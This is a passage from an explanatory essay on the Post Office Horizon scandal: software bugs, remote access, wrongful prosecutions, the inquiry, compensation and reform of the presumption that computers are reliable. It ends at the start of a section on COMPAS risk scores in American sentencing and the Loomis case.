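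| Repeats | Cash recorded as arriving | Cash actually in the pouch | False shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | £8,000 | £8,000 | £0 |
| 1 | £16,000 | £8,000 | £8,000 |
| 2 | £24,000 | £8,000 | £16,000 |
| 3 | £32,000 | £8,000 | £24,000 |

The main branch showed no discrepancy, according to a document published by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025). So Horizon had recorded £8,000 leaving one place and £32,000 arriving at the other.

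A program that compared the two figures would have caught this at once. Worden told the court that such a comparison was straightforward for Horizon. But Jenkins wrote in his report that the automatic matching of cash movements did not cover transfers between branches, though he thought there might be a manual check. Fraser rejected Worden's evidence on this point because Horizon had failed to detect the bug for five years.

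When Fujitsu searched its records, it found 112 possible cases of the Dalmellington error from 2010 to 2015, 65 of them in the first year. Only about 950 of some 11,075 branches could make such transfers, according to an email by Chambers in the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Outreach rems* (2015). In 108 of the 112 cases, the subpostmaster had reversed the duplicate or the Post Office had corrected it at the time. The Post Office attributed two of the other four, for £25,000 and £2,500, to cash pouches that shared a barcode. Fraser found no evidence that any subpostmaster ultimately had to pay for a Dalmellington error.

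That counts in favour of the Post Office's checks, but the corrections did not lead anyone to the bug. A duplicate made by the program looked exactly like one made by a person entering the same delivery twice, as the Post Office's own barrister pointed out at trial. Jenkins noted that some branches had apparently assumed they had mistyped the amount, and had asked for a correction on that basis.

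This was a reasonable assumption given the numbers. Worden said that the correction process for cash deliveries ran about 20,000 times a year, or roughly 120,000 times over the period. The 112 Dalmellington cases were about one in a thousand of those corrections, so someone handling a correction would usually have been right to suspect a mistake by the user. But this did not show that the user was at fault in any particular case, or that a user who had made a mistake had stolen anything.

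Worden relied on a broader version of the same argument. He reasoned that a serious bug would affect many branches often, so the Post Office would soon notice the pattern and have the bug fixed. Fraser called this supposition. Some of Horizon's faults depended on how fast a person worked or on the exact moment a connection failed, much as the Therac-25's fatal error depended on how quickly the operator typed.

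### Entries the branch had not made

Counter staff typed in most of a branch's transactions, but entries could also come from elsewhere. The Post Office could send a transaction correction, which took effect only after the subpostmaster accepted it. Later versions of Horizon also brought in figures from other businesses, such as lottery sales, which the subpostmaster had to acknowledge and could not reject. Fujitsu could insert entries without the subpostmaster having to accept them. This ability, along with Fujitsu's wider access to branch data from outside the branch, became known as remote access.

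In autumn 2010, people at Fujitsu and the Post Office discussed how to repair the mismatch. One option was for Fujitsu to write a value directly into each branch's accounts. According to notes of the discussion, this could lead to accusations of "tampering" and had "moral implications" if the Post Office changed a branch's data without informing the branch. The group preferred to adjust the central accounts and then bill or refund the subpostmaster, although the notes also list the risk that this might reveal to branches that Horizon could lose data.

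Ismay, the Post Office's head of product and branch accounting, wrote in an internal email, *Branch data and balancing issue* (2010), that, as he understood it, the Post Office had always rejected direct adjustments. But Fraser found that Fujitsu had corrected one affected branch's accounts by inserting an entry, while the Post Office had used transaction corrections for the others.

Support staff may need to be able to change branch data to repair damage, and that ability does not show that anyone used it dishonestly. *Foundation Report* (Worden and Emery, 2018), a background paper drafted by the Post Office's experts for the litigation, discussed malicious changes to branch data. Jenkins commented that such changes were "clearly technically possible" for Fujitsu employees but would benefit nobody.

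His point counts against deliberate sabotage. But an engineer making an honest repair can enter the wrong amount, or add a sum that should have been subtracted, and a subpostmaster who does not know about the entry cannot check it. Prosecutors usually inferred that false figures in a branch's accounts must have come from someone in the branch. Remote access weakened that inference, but to challenge it, a defendant needed to know that Fujitsu could change the accounts remotely and to see the records of when it had done so.

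### From a shortfall to a prosecution

The standard contract made subpostmasters liable for losses caused by their own negligence, carelessness or error, and for losses caused by their assistants. Read literally, it required a real loss for which someone in the branch was to blame. In practice, the Post Office tended to treat Horizon's figure as proof of the loss and expected the subpostmaster to explain it. Worden and Emery wrote that one reason the figures had to be accurate was that subpostmasters typically bore shortfalls personally.

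A subpostmaster with a shortfall could call the Post Office's helpline. This worked at Dalmellington in 2015, when the helpline ruled out user error and passed the case to Fujitsu, according to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Peak Incident Management System Report*. But that subpostmaster had receipts showing the same £8,000 four times, and Horizon was already a public controversy. A caller who knew only that the month's total was wrong gave the helpline much less evidence.

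Horizon had no option for disputing a shortfall. A subpostmaster with a shortfall at the end of a trading period had to choose either "make good", which meant paying at once, or "settle centrally", which meant asking for time to pay, before the next period could begin. To dispute the amount, the subpostmaster had to accept it in Horizon first and then raise the matter with the Post Office separately.

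Some subpostmasters who could not pay a shortfall, or feared losing the branch if they admitted a large one, recorded in Horizon that the missing cash was in the safe. The branch then balanced and could open in the morning, but the subpostmaster had made a false statement in the accounts, which can amount to the crime of false accounting. The shortfall carried over into the next period, along with any new one. By the time anyone investigated, there was real evidence of a false declaration, even if no money had ever been lost.

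Post Office auditors could visit at any time to count the cash and stock. They compared their count with the totals Horizon had calculated, but if the two disagreed, they could not tell which was wrong without more work. The Post Office might then suspend the subpostmaster, who lost an income and easy access to the branch's records.

If the Post Office suspected a crime, its own investigators interviewed the subpostmaster under caution, a formal warning that the answers could be used as evidence. They wanted to know where the money had gone. A subpostmaster who had taken nothing could not tell them, and an investigator who was sure Horizon was right could easily mistake "I don't know" for evasion.

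In England and Wales, a company can bring a private prosecution without going through the police or the Crown Prosecution Service. The Post Office had investigators and lawyers to do this. It was the supposed victim of the theft, the creditor seeking repayment and the prosecutor deciding which records were relevant. Its business also depended on the software whose accuracy was in question. In some cases it dropped a charge of theft when the defendant admitted false accounting and repaid the money, so no court examined whether the money had been missing.

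An independent prosecutor would not necessarily have asked harder questions. In Scotland and Northern Ireland, where public prosecutors decided whether to prosecute, courts also convicted subpostmasters on Horizon evidence.

### Lee Castleton's account books

Lee Castleton ran a branch in Bridlington, Yorkshire, until the Post Office suspended him in 2004. It sued him for a shortfall of about £25,000, and he represented himself at the trial.

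Castleton argued that Horizon had created the shortfall. Judge Richard Havery decided against him in January 2007, finding that the system had been working properly in all material respects and that the loss was real. The judge relied partly on the accounts Castleton had signed at the branch. When an agent signs an account for the business he works for, it can be treated as settled unless he proves it wrong. Horizon had calculated the figures in Castleton's accounts, and the court required him to disprove them.

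The legal route differed from the presumption of reliability, but it had much the same effect on Castleton. He needed evidence from inside a system that belonged to his opponent and its contractor.

*Claimant's Skeleton Argument* (2026), a document from his later attempt to overturn the judgment, says that some of this evidence existed. According to his lawyers, Chambers told a public inquiry in 2023 that while she was preparing for the trial in 2006, her manager instructed her that the Known Error Log was not to be disclosed. This is one side's case, and no court had ruled on it when the lawyers wrote the document. By then the Post Office accepted that the 2007 judgment was wrong, but not that it had obtained the judgment by fraud.

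The log could have given Castleton a list of known problems to check his transactions against. Without it, he had to search thousands of entries for an unknown error. Even so, the log might not have explained the disputed sum. Chambers's remark about a fault that had been "around for years" dates from the year of the trial, but it does not show that the fault ever affected Castleton's branch. The judge ordered Castleton to pay the Post Office's legal costs of about £321,000, more than twelve times the disputed sum, and he went bankrupt.

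### Seema Misra's trial

Seema Misra ran the branch at West Byfleet in Surrey. Auditors found a shortfall of about £74,000 there in January 2008, and the Post Office charged her with theft and false accounting. She admitted false accounting, having covered up shortfalls she could not explain, but denied theft. Her theft trial opened at Guildford Crown Court on 11 October 2010.

Misra had lawyers and a computer expert, Charles McLachlan, who proposed several ways in which Horizon might have gone wrong. But the defence needed evidence of a fault to overcome the presumption that the system was reliable, and McLachlan could not establish whether any of these faults had occurred without more of Fujitsu's records. Her lawyers asked the court more than once to halt the case because the Post Office had failed to provide material, but the court refused.

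Horizon's audit store kept a detailed record of every branch's transactions, which might have helped. Jenkins later observed that these logs showed exactly what had happened with the Dalmellington bug. But Fujitsu had a system of charges for supplying audit data, and Fraser (2019), in *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"*, records a dispute over whether the charges had discouraged the Post Office from asking for it.

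From 2011, another bug caused some Horizon Online branches to receive year-old suspense-account figures as if they were new, which left one branch with a false loss of £9,799.88. Fraser concluded that the Post Office's ordinary management data would have been wrong, although the audit record was correct. This weakened the Post Office's claim that the management data was good enough for investigating a shortfall.

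The jury at Guildford heard about Callendar Square, as a problem that Fujitsu had since fixed, but not about the mismatch bug. Jenkins, who testified for the prosecution as Fujitsu's expert, had written his paper on the mismatch bug on 29 September, less than two weeks before the trial opened. The footer on the published copy shows that it was printed on the afternoon of 8 October from a folder with the name of Jarnail Singh, a lawyer in the Post Office's criminal team, but does not show who read it.

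The mismatch cannot have caused Misra's shortfall, because it arose in Horizon Online, which did not exist until two years after she lost her branch. It was still relevant to her case, because the prosecution relied on Horizon's general reliability and on the assurance that Fujitsu would detect errors. This recent fault had gone unexplained for months and had left branch screens in conflict with the central accounts. The notes of the companies' discussions listed the fault's likely effects, including an impact on legal cases in which branches disputed Horizon's data.

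The jury convicted Misra of theft on 21 October 2010, and the judge sentenced her, while she was pregnant, to 15 months in prison. After the verdict, Singh wrote to colleagues that he hoped the case would dissuade other defendants from attacking Horizon. Those defendants' lawyers would now have to explain why a jury had rejected the same argument.

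## Horizon challenged, 2009 to 2026: quashed convictions and unfinished reform

The argument that Misra's jury rejected had been public since May 2009, when the trade magazine Computer Weekly told the stories of seven subpostmasters who blamed Horizon for their shortfalls. Many subpostmasters have since recalled that the helpline told them nobody else was having trouble, much as AECL told Fritz Hager that it knew of no other Therac-25 accidents. Once they could compare notes, they knew the helpline's claim was untrue. Later in 2009 some of them formed the Justice for Subpostmasters Alliance, led by Alan Bates, who had lost his branch in Llandudno, north Wales, after disputing Horizon's figures.

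Similar complaints from unconnected people were a reason to investigate, though they did not prove a fault. The more than 11,000 branches were bound to include some thieves and some careless bookkeepers, and both had reason to blame the computer. Somebody outside the Post Office and Fujitsu had to see Fujitsu's records to tell these people apart from the victims of a bug.

### The accountants and the barrister

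A group of MPs led by James Arbuthnot pressed the Post Office to let outsiders examine the complaints. In 2012 it hired Second Sight, a small firm of forensic accountants. In its interim report of July 2013, Second Sight wrote that it had so far found no evidence of system-wide problems with the software, a finding the Post Office emphasised. But the report also revealed that two bugs had affected 76 branches. One was the receipts and payments mismatch, which Jenkins had written up just before Misra's trial.

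The Post Office set up a mediation scheme for complainants, then ended Second Sight's appointment in March 2015. In its final report that April, the firm criticised the Post Office for suing and prosecuting people without first finding out what had caused their shortfalls.

The interim report had also led to a more damaging document. Simon Clarke was a barrister at Cartwright King, a law firm that handled prosecutions for the Post Office. He learned that Jenkins had told Second Sight about the bugs, although Jenkins had given statements in criminal cases without mentioning them. On 15 July 2013 Clarke advised the Post Office that Jenkins had failed in his duty as an expert witness, that it should not use him again, and that it had breached its own duties as a prosecutor. (Jenkins later told the public inquiry that nobody had properly explained an expert's duties to him.)

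The Post Office stopped prosecuting on Horizon evidence that autumn, but it did not give Clarke's advice to the people Jenkins's evidence had helped to convict. Their lawyers first saw it in November 2020. According to Volume 1 of the final report by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), prosecutors in Scotland and Northern Ireland kept bringing cases against subpostmasters for some years after 2013 and relied on Horizon in most of them.

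### Bates v Post Office

By 2016 Bates and his allies had enough claimants, about 555, to bring a group action in the High Court. Unlike Castleton, who had defended himself, they had lawyers, an investor to pay them, and a computer expert who could study the Known Error Log and thousands of Peaks. The Post Office resisted releasing these records, but the court made it hand over many of them.

Mr Justice Fraser gave two main judgments. The first, in March 2019, dealt with the contract. He held that the Post Office owed subpostmasters a duty of good faith. He also held that accepting the figure on the screen so that the branch could open did not settle the debt if the subpostmaster had disputed the shortfall with the helpline. This undid much of the reasoning that had defeated Castleton. The Post Office responded, halfway through the second trial, by asking Fraser to step down for apparent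 bias. He refused, and the Court of Appeal denied the Post Office permission to appeal.

In December 2019, days before the second judgment, the Post Office agreed to pay £57.75 million. Most of it went to the claimants' lawyers and funders. In that judgment, Fraser found that bugs in both versions of Horizon had caused false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu could change a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster knowing.

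### 39 convictions, a television drama and an Act of Parliament

A civil judgment does not overturn a criminal conviction, so people who had been convicted had to appeal separately. Many went through the Criminal Cases Review Commission (CCRC), the public body that investigates possible miscarriages of justice. The CCRC's *39 Convictions Quashed in Post Office Cases* records that the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions on 23 April 2021, after Southwark Crown Court had quashed six. Misra's was one of the 39.

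The court ruled that the Post Office's failures to investigate and disclose were so serious that prosecuting any of these cases was "an affront to the conscience of the court". It did not have to decide which bug, if any, had caused each shortfall. That mattered to people like Misra, who could never have proved the cause of a loss from 2008.

Progress after that was slow, and by the end of 2023 judges had quashed fewer than 100 convictions. Each person had to come forward, but some had died, some had pleaded guilty and some wanted nothing more to do with courts. In the first week of January 2024, the broadcaster ITV showed a four-part drama, *Mr Bates vs The Post Office*. In the Press Association report *Post Office scandal*, Lloyd writes that the campaign "accelerated dramatically" afterwards. Ministers now had to answer millions of viewers who had seen what the software did to people. New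 evidence cannot explain the change, because the drama's central facts had been in Fraser's judgments for four years.

Parliament passed the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act on 24 May 2024. The Act quashed convictions for theft, fraud, false accounting and similar offences all at once. It applied to people who had worked in a branch that used Horizon, if the Post Office or a public prosecutor had brought the case. It covered England, Wales and Northern Ireland. Scotland passed its own Act soon afterwards.

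Some lawyers objected that politicians should not overturn the decisions of courts. Ministers also accepted that the Act would probably clear some people who had stolen. But the alternative was to examine hundreds of old cases one at a time, often without the original records, while elderly people waited. The Act gave convicted people the benefit of the doubt where the evidence could no longer settle a case, and in that respect it reversed the earlier mistake.

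The legislation did not cover cases that the Court of Appeal had already rejected, or prosecutions by the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits. Computer Weekly's *'It beggars belief' as DWP 'drags its heels' over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reports that the department, with the Post Office's support, prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters over benefit fraud.

### What the inquiry found about the people affected

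Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, chairs the public inquiry. He published Volume 1 of its report in July 2025, ahead of the rest, because he wanted to begin with the harm people suffered and thought his recommendations on compensation were urgent.

| Group | Number given in Volume 1 |
|---|---|
| People convicted on Horizon evidence across the UK | About 1,000 |
| People prosecuted but not convicted | 50 to 60, possibly more |
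| People eligible for compensation in mid-2025 | About 10,000 |
| Deaths that families attribute to suicide because of Horizon | 13 |
| Witnesses who had contemplated suicide | At least 59, of whom 10 had attempted it |

Six of the 13 who died were subpostmasters. Williams did not have the medical evidence to say that Horizon caused the deaths, but he did not rule it out as "a real possibility", and he thought other deaths might have gone unreported. The Post Office did not challenge witnesses' accounts of their suffering, and Williams made no findings on the details of individual cases. The figures show how widespread the harm was, but it is less certain how much of each person's illness or debt Horizon caused.

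Most of those affected never appeared in a criminal court. The Post Office suspended thousands of subpostmasters over apparent shortfalls. Some paid and got their branches back, while others paid until they could no longer afford to continue. Those acquitted by juries often suffered too, because local newspapers gave the charge more space than the verdict and neighbours kept avoiding them. After a conviction, the Post Office could also seek a confiscation order, with more time in prison for anyone who failed to pay.

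### Misplaced trust or self-protection

Williams found that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, "knew or, at the very least, should have known" that the first version of Horizon could show false losses. Those who should have known may have trusted the software too much and failed to check it, but those who knew let colleagues tell courts that it was reliable even though they did not trust it themselves. Williams was satisfied that a number of employees at both the Post Office and Fujitsu knew that Horizon Online could also show false losses. He also found that some people at Fujitsu had discovered the problem before Horizon reached the branches.

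He has left the evidence for these findings to later volumes, and an inquiry cannot by law rule on anyone's civil or criminal liability. Volume 1 also does not show that the people who knew about the faults were the ones who prosecuted. A Fujitsu support engineer could have known about a bug that a Post Office investigator, interviewing a subpostmaster the same week, had never heard of.

Good evidence suggests that many people sincerely believed in Horizon. Judge Havery and the Guildford jury had no stake in its reputation. The staff who corrected branch accounts dealt with many user mistakes, so they had some reason to expect another. Guilty pleas probably strengthened the belief. Williams explains that lawyers would have told defendants that a theft conviction probably meant prison, while a guilty plea to false accounting would probably bring a suspended or community sentence. An innocent,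 frightened person could reasonably plead guilty on that advice, and the Post Office could then count the plea as further evidence that Horizon was right.

But belief in the software cannot explain how the Post Office handled the evidence against it. In 2010, Post Office staff discussed how the mismatch bug might affect legal cases, and the Post Office then went ahead with the prosecution of Misra without telling the jury about the bug. It received Clarke's advice in 2013 and kept it from the people it might have helped. It then defended Horizon in court for years. In Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), a reprint of the official record, Lord Beamish, a Labour peer who campaigns for subpostmasters, puts the cost of that defence at more than £100 million.

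Some of this conduct has a less damning explanation. Companies normally keep legal advice confidential, and a company that believes in its case may spend heavily on fighting it. But part of a prosecutor's duty of disclosure continues after a conviction. Anyone at the Post Office who read and understood Clarke's advice could no longer explain their conduct as simple trust in Horizon.

The balance between the two explanations probably changed over time. In the early 2000s an investigator might honestly have thought that Horizon was sound and that the complaints were excuses. Each conviction then made it harder to think otherwise, because a manager who admitted that Horizon might be wrong in one case would have had to reopen the others. When Volume 1 appeared, Post Office chair Nigel Railton apologised and said, "Lots of people made choices over two decades". That description fits the evidence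 better than a single conspiracy or mistake, though it leaves open who made which choice and what they knew. The later volumes or the police investigation may establish this.

### Capture, the software before Horizon

Some branches used an earlier Post Office program called Capture between 1992 and 2000. It ran on a computer in the branch and had no network, so there was no central record of its transactions like the one Fujitsu could check for Horizon. In 2024 the consultancy Kroll, which the government had hired to investigate, found a reasonable likelihood that Capture could create false shortfalls.

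By November 2026 the CCRC had sent three Capture convictions to the Court of Appeal, those of Patricia Owen, Steve Marston and Narinder Aujla. Aujla's account closely resembles those of Horizon's victims. He ran a branch in Dudley, in the English Midlands, and began seeing discrepancies about a year after he started using Capture. He covered the small ones with his own money. When they grew, helpline staff told him to roll the losses over to the next week, and the total increased each time he did. In autumn 1996 auditors found £10,000 missing. A jury convicted him of theft in March 1998, and the judge sentenced him to four months in prison. He later repaid the £10,000 in instalments.

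Owen's case is more troubling because her solicitors had found evidence against the software at the time. In 1997 they commissioned a report from a computing consultancy, MFC Partnership, which identified several faults that a user would not necessarily notice, but Owen was still convicted. She and Aujla were both prosecuted while section 69 was in force, which is a further reason to doubt that reviving it would be enough.

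Owen has since died. When her case reached the Court of Appeal, the Post Office opposed it. Lord Beamish called this "defending the indefensible". He told the House of Lords in March 2026 that there were fewer than 30 Capture cases and that the court should treat them as it had treated the Horizon cases. Computer Weekly's *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* (2026) reports that an influential group had told the Post Office there was a "clear case" that the convictions were unsafe.

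The 2024 Act dealt only with Horizon, so the Capture cases need another route. It can reasonably be argued that each should be examined separately, because Kroll's finding that the program could create a shortfall does not show that it created Aujla's. But the CCRC argues that the prosecutions were an abuse of process, and a court can accept that without finding the bug. Owen's husband, now elderly, probably could not reconstruct figures from a 1990s branch computer either. If the court requires proof of a particular error, the people with the oldest cases will have the least chance of success, whether or not they were innocent.

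### The attempt to change the presumption

None of the judgments changed the presumption of reliability. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice issued a call for evidence, open until April, on whether criminal courts should keep it.

The ministry did not commit to a replacement, but it suggested that a new rule should cover evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the results of a fraud-detection program. The rule would exclude evidence that a device merely captures or records, such as text messages, photographs, breathalyser readings and reports of what police found on a phone.

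The ministry's distinction between recording data and generating it is hard to maintain. A breathalyser calculates its reading from a sensor's signal, and a phone report depends on a program that finds and interprets the data. Horizon did both. It recorded the sale of a stamp as the clerk entered it, but it calculated the shortfall at the end of the month. A dispute could concern either the recorded entries or the calculation.

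The ministry's practical worry was that prosecutors bring very large numbers of cases for driving offences, many of which depend on a device. If each case needed a witness to explain the software, the courts could be overwhelmed, even though almost nobody disputes the readings. There is also a reason of principle for treating these devices differently. The government approves types of breathalyser and speed camera before police can rely on them in court, while nobody outside the two companies had to approve Horizon before the Post Office used it to prosecute people.

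Reformers have proposed several ways around the problem:

- In 2020 a group of lawyers and computer scientists recommended working in two stages. The party relying on a computer would first hand over records of its known faults and how it was managed, and would have to prove its reliability only if those records raised a real doubt.
- An amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill would have removed the presumption in criminal cases. Prosecutors would have had to give a "reasonable demonstration" of the reliability of any hardware and software they relied on, according to Parallel Parliament's record of the committee debate in February 2026. JUSTICE's *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), a briefing by a law reform charity, supported it.
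- By March 2026 ministers were planning to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how courts and lawyers handle a case, and to leave the presumption itself alone.

The ministers' plan avoids the problem of defining computer evidence in a statute, and new rules take less time than an Act. When the Lords debated the plan on 10 March, peers who wanted to abolish the presumption cautiously welcomed it. Arbuthnot, by now a member of the Lords, was willing to give the minister the benefit of the doubt, but complained that the law would still treat computer evidence as reliable when everyone knew it often was not. Baroness Kidron, an independent peer, called the plan a "quick fix" and asked how someone could dispute a system's output without proper access to the system.

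Her question is a good test for any of these schemes. A rule requiring the prosecution to describe its system in general terms would have done little for McLachlan, Misra's expert, who needed the error log, the support tickets and the transaction data for one branch. Even a duty to hand over those records depends on the prosecutor looking for them honestly, and the Post Office broke the disclosure duties it already had.

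Arbuthnot also asked whether the government would change the rules for civil courts. The ministry's consultation covered only criminal cases, but Castleton lost his money in a civil case, and far more subpostmasters paid a disputed debt than stood trial. In September 2026, seventeen months after the consultation closed, the ministry was still promising on its website to publish a summary of the responses.

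### Compensation, charges and the final report at the end of 2026

Several schemes compensate Horizon's victims, depending on whether they were convicted, joined the Bates litigation or only paid shortfalls. The largest scheme, for this last group, lets claimants take a fixed £75,000 or ask for an individual assessment, which may bring more but takes longer. Williams recommended that the government pay for legal advice on this choice, and that claimants who asked for an assessment be able to switch to the fixed sum after seeing the first offer. He also wanted assessors to aim for the top of the range that a court would award.

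His recommendations include a permanent public body to compensate people wronged by public bodies. The Post Office, which had billed subpostmasters for the false debts, also received and decided claims under the shortfall scheme. He wanted a rule preventing it from offering less than an independent panel recommended. He proposed that the scheme close in November 2025, but ministers extended the deadline to 31 January 2026 to give vulnerable people more time, according to Parallel Parliament's *Monday 13th October 2025* (2025).

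By 30 September 2026 the redress schemes had paid about £1,731 million to more than 14,000 people, an average of a little over £120,000 each. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals* gives these figures and reports that 87% of the Horizon claims received were settled. The department planned to let people who had accepted £75,000 ask for an independent review if they thought it too little. Capture claimants had received just over £9 million. The deadline to apply is 31 March 2027 for Capture claimants and 31 July for people with Horizon convictions. A separate scheme for relatives was expected to begin processing claims early in 2027. The government has also ordered an investigation into other software that branches used before Horizon.

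The police investigation is at an earlier stage. Rowe, in *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe*, reported in late 2026 that officers had identified 15 suspects among more than 50 people of interest and had interviewed 12 of the suspects under caution. They were still preparing files for prosecutors to consider. Earlier that year, their commander had said he would need 210 investigators to finish those files by late 2027 or early 2028, but he had 135.

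The inquiry's remaining five volumes have also taken longer than Williams expected. *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* (Williams, 2026), published in July 2026, explained that he had to warn everyone he meant to criticise and then consider their replies, and that he would publish the volumes together. They were still unpublished in mid-November. *UK police focus on 15 suspects in Horizon case*, a UA.News article relaying a BBC report, gives early 2027 as the expected date.

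Those volumes should also say more about the version of Horizon that branches have used since 2017. Fraser thought it far more robust than its predecessors, and Williams began his inquiry with much the same assumption. But in Volume 1 he warned that evidence from Fujitsu and subpostmasters using the system meant this assumption might "no longer be wholly justified".

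## Risk scores in American criminal courts, 1998 to 2018

A risk score is a forecast, so it is much harder to refute in a single case than a Horizon shortfall, which was a claim about the past that the right records could disprove. If a judge imprisons someone because of a high score, nobody can find out what that person would have done if free. If the judge releases the person, who then does not reoffend, the score may still have been reasonable, because it meant only that many similar people had reoffended. The best-known disputes over risk scores in American courts concern COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions).

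### What COMPAS asks

The company Northpointe, now called Equivant, developed COMPAS in 1998. The Dartmouth press release *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) reports that the software's forecasts of reoffending came into use in 2000 and that it had since scored more than a million offenders.

The scores draw on 137 questions, according to *Machine Bias*, a 2016 investigation by the non-profit newsroom ProPublica. Defendants answer some, and staff fill in others from criminal records or their own impressions. The Society Pages, a sociology website, quotes one question asking the interviewer whether the person is a suspected or admitted gang member, and another asking how often the person has barely enough money to get by.

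The program weights the answers, combines them and compares the result with a reference group of offenders to produce a score from 1 to 10. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. A score of 8 does not mean an 80% chance of reoffending. Northpointe treats the weights as a trade secret, but discloses in its user guide that the scores depend largely on criminal history and to a limited extent on factors that can change, such as drug use.

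The Wisconsin Supreme Court's opinion in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the leading case on COMPAS, describes the report that a judge sees. Three bars show the risk of misconduct before trial, of any reoffending and of violent reoffending. A separate part lists needs such as housing, work and treatment for addiction. The labels can mislead. Wisconsin's Department of Corrections warned its staff that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a record of breaking the terms of supervision would score medium or high for violence, even with no violent offences.

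### From the probation office to the sentencing hearing

Northpointe designed COMPAS to help corrections staff decide where to place offenders, how closely to supervise them and what treatment to offer. The tool suited these decisions, because a department with limited places on a drug programme has to choose somehow, though mistakes could still matter. Sentencing has other purposes, including punishment and deterrence, and a forecast of reoffending doesn't show how much punishment someone deserves. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) notes that the program's developer said he had not designed it for sentencing.

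States had respectable reasons for giving judges the scores anyway. In 2007 the chief justices of the American states called for sentencing based on research into what reduces reoffending. The American Bar Association, the main lawyers' body, feared that imprisoning low-risk people alongside high-risk ones would make them more likely to offend again. Judges had often assessed risk by intuition, which Meehl had shown to be less accurate than a formula. By 2016 Kentucky required its judges to consider a risk assessment at sentencing, and several other states had similar rules.

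Wisconsin's Department of Corrections adopted COMPAS statewide in 2012. Judges then received the results attached to the presentence investigation report, which describes the defendant's background. The report in Loomis's case warned that risk scores were not intended to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone went to prison.

### State v. Loomis

Prosecutors in La Crosse accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The prosecutor cited the scores at sentencing, despite the warning in the report, and so did the judge, who told Loomis that the assessment identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community." The judge ruled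 out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, his record under supervision and the risk scores. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and then five under supervision.

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. He argued that the use of COMPAS had violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair legal procedure, in three ways.

Eric Loomis argued that he had a right to be sentenced on accurate information and could not check the accuracy of his COMPAS score because the company kept its method secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court replied that he could see the score, dispute it, and check the accompanying list of 21 questions and answers about his criminal history. The court also reviewed research on whether COMPAS worked, which was mixed. A 2007 report for California's prison system had found no sound evidence that it predicted reoffending there. A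 later California study judged it reliable, although its violence scale fell short of the usual standard. A New York study found it satisfactory, but nobody had completed such a study for Wisconsin.

Loomis also had a right to an individualized sentence, but COMPAS scores describe groups. His expert witness, David Thompson, compared COMPAS to how insurers set premiums for classes of driver. The court agreed that a sentence determined by the score might therefore be unlawful, but held that a score could help a judge who weighed it with other facts about the person.

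Loomis's remaining argument was that COMPAS took account of his sex. The two sides disagreed about how it did this. Loomis thought the program treated being male as a risk factor, while the state's lawyers said it used the same assessment for everyone and then compared each person with others of the same sex. The court decided that using sex made the scores more accurate, so it was not discriminatory. Data from Florida lend this some support. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports that 61% of men rated high risk there reoffended within two years, against 48% of women with the same rating, so ignoring sex can exaggerate a woman's risk. But the method the state's lawyers described could also exaggerate it, because a woman who ranks high among women may still be a lower risk than a man who ranks high among men.

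In July 2016 all seven justices upheld the sentence. They ruled that a judge may not use a risk score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and may not treat it as the deciding factor on whether the person can live safely in the community under supervision. The judge must also give independent reasons for the sentence. Any presentence report with a COMPAS score must set out these limits and carry five written warnings:

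- The company has refused to disclose how COMPAS weighs factors or calculates scores.
- The scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS rates a disproportionate number of minority offenders as high risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet completed a study to check it on Wisconsin's population. Such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.
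- Northpointe developed COMPAS for decisions on treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing.

These rules are hard to apply. A judge may use the score to help decide whether a defendant can live safely in the community, but not whether to send the defendant to prison. These are often the same question, because a judge who decides that a defendant cannot live safely in the community has usually decided on prison too. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack tried to clarify the ruling in a separate opinion, writing that judges may consider COMPAS but not rely on it, a difference that an appeal court would struggle to detect. The judge who sentenced Loomis had listed the score among his reasons, but later said that he would have passed exactly the same sentence without it. The Supreme Court accepted this and concluded that he had given the score little or no weight.

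The trial judge may well have been right that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. He had found the prosecution's account of the shooting more believable than Loomis's, and Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the same sentence if nobody had mentioned COMPAS. Nobody showed that the score was wrong. The case is therefore weak evidence that COMPAS lengthened a sentence, but it shows how little the courts knew about the program. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the justices had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and had received few answers. The court had also turned down an offer to file a brief from Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, although Abrahamson wrote that the court "needed all the help it could get."

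*Algorithmic Injustice*, a law journal article, argues that the ruling failed to protect defendants' rights. The warnings may have little value, since Skitka's students made no fewer errors when the word "Verify" appeared beside every instruction. Judges have more time and training than students in a flight simulation, but they face a similar difficulty, because they can't work out from a warning that a score may be inaccurate whether it is too high, or by how much.

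### Glenn Rodríguez and question 19

The same month, a parole board in New York turned down Glenn Rodríguez, who had found a mistake in his COMPAS assessment. Rebecca Wexler, a lawyer at the Legal Aid Society of New York City, told his story in *Code of Silence* (Washington Monthly, 2017) and *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (The New York Times, 2017).

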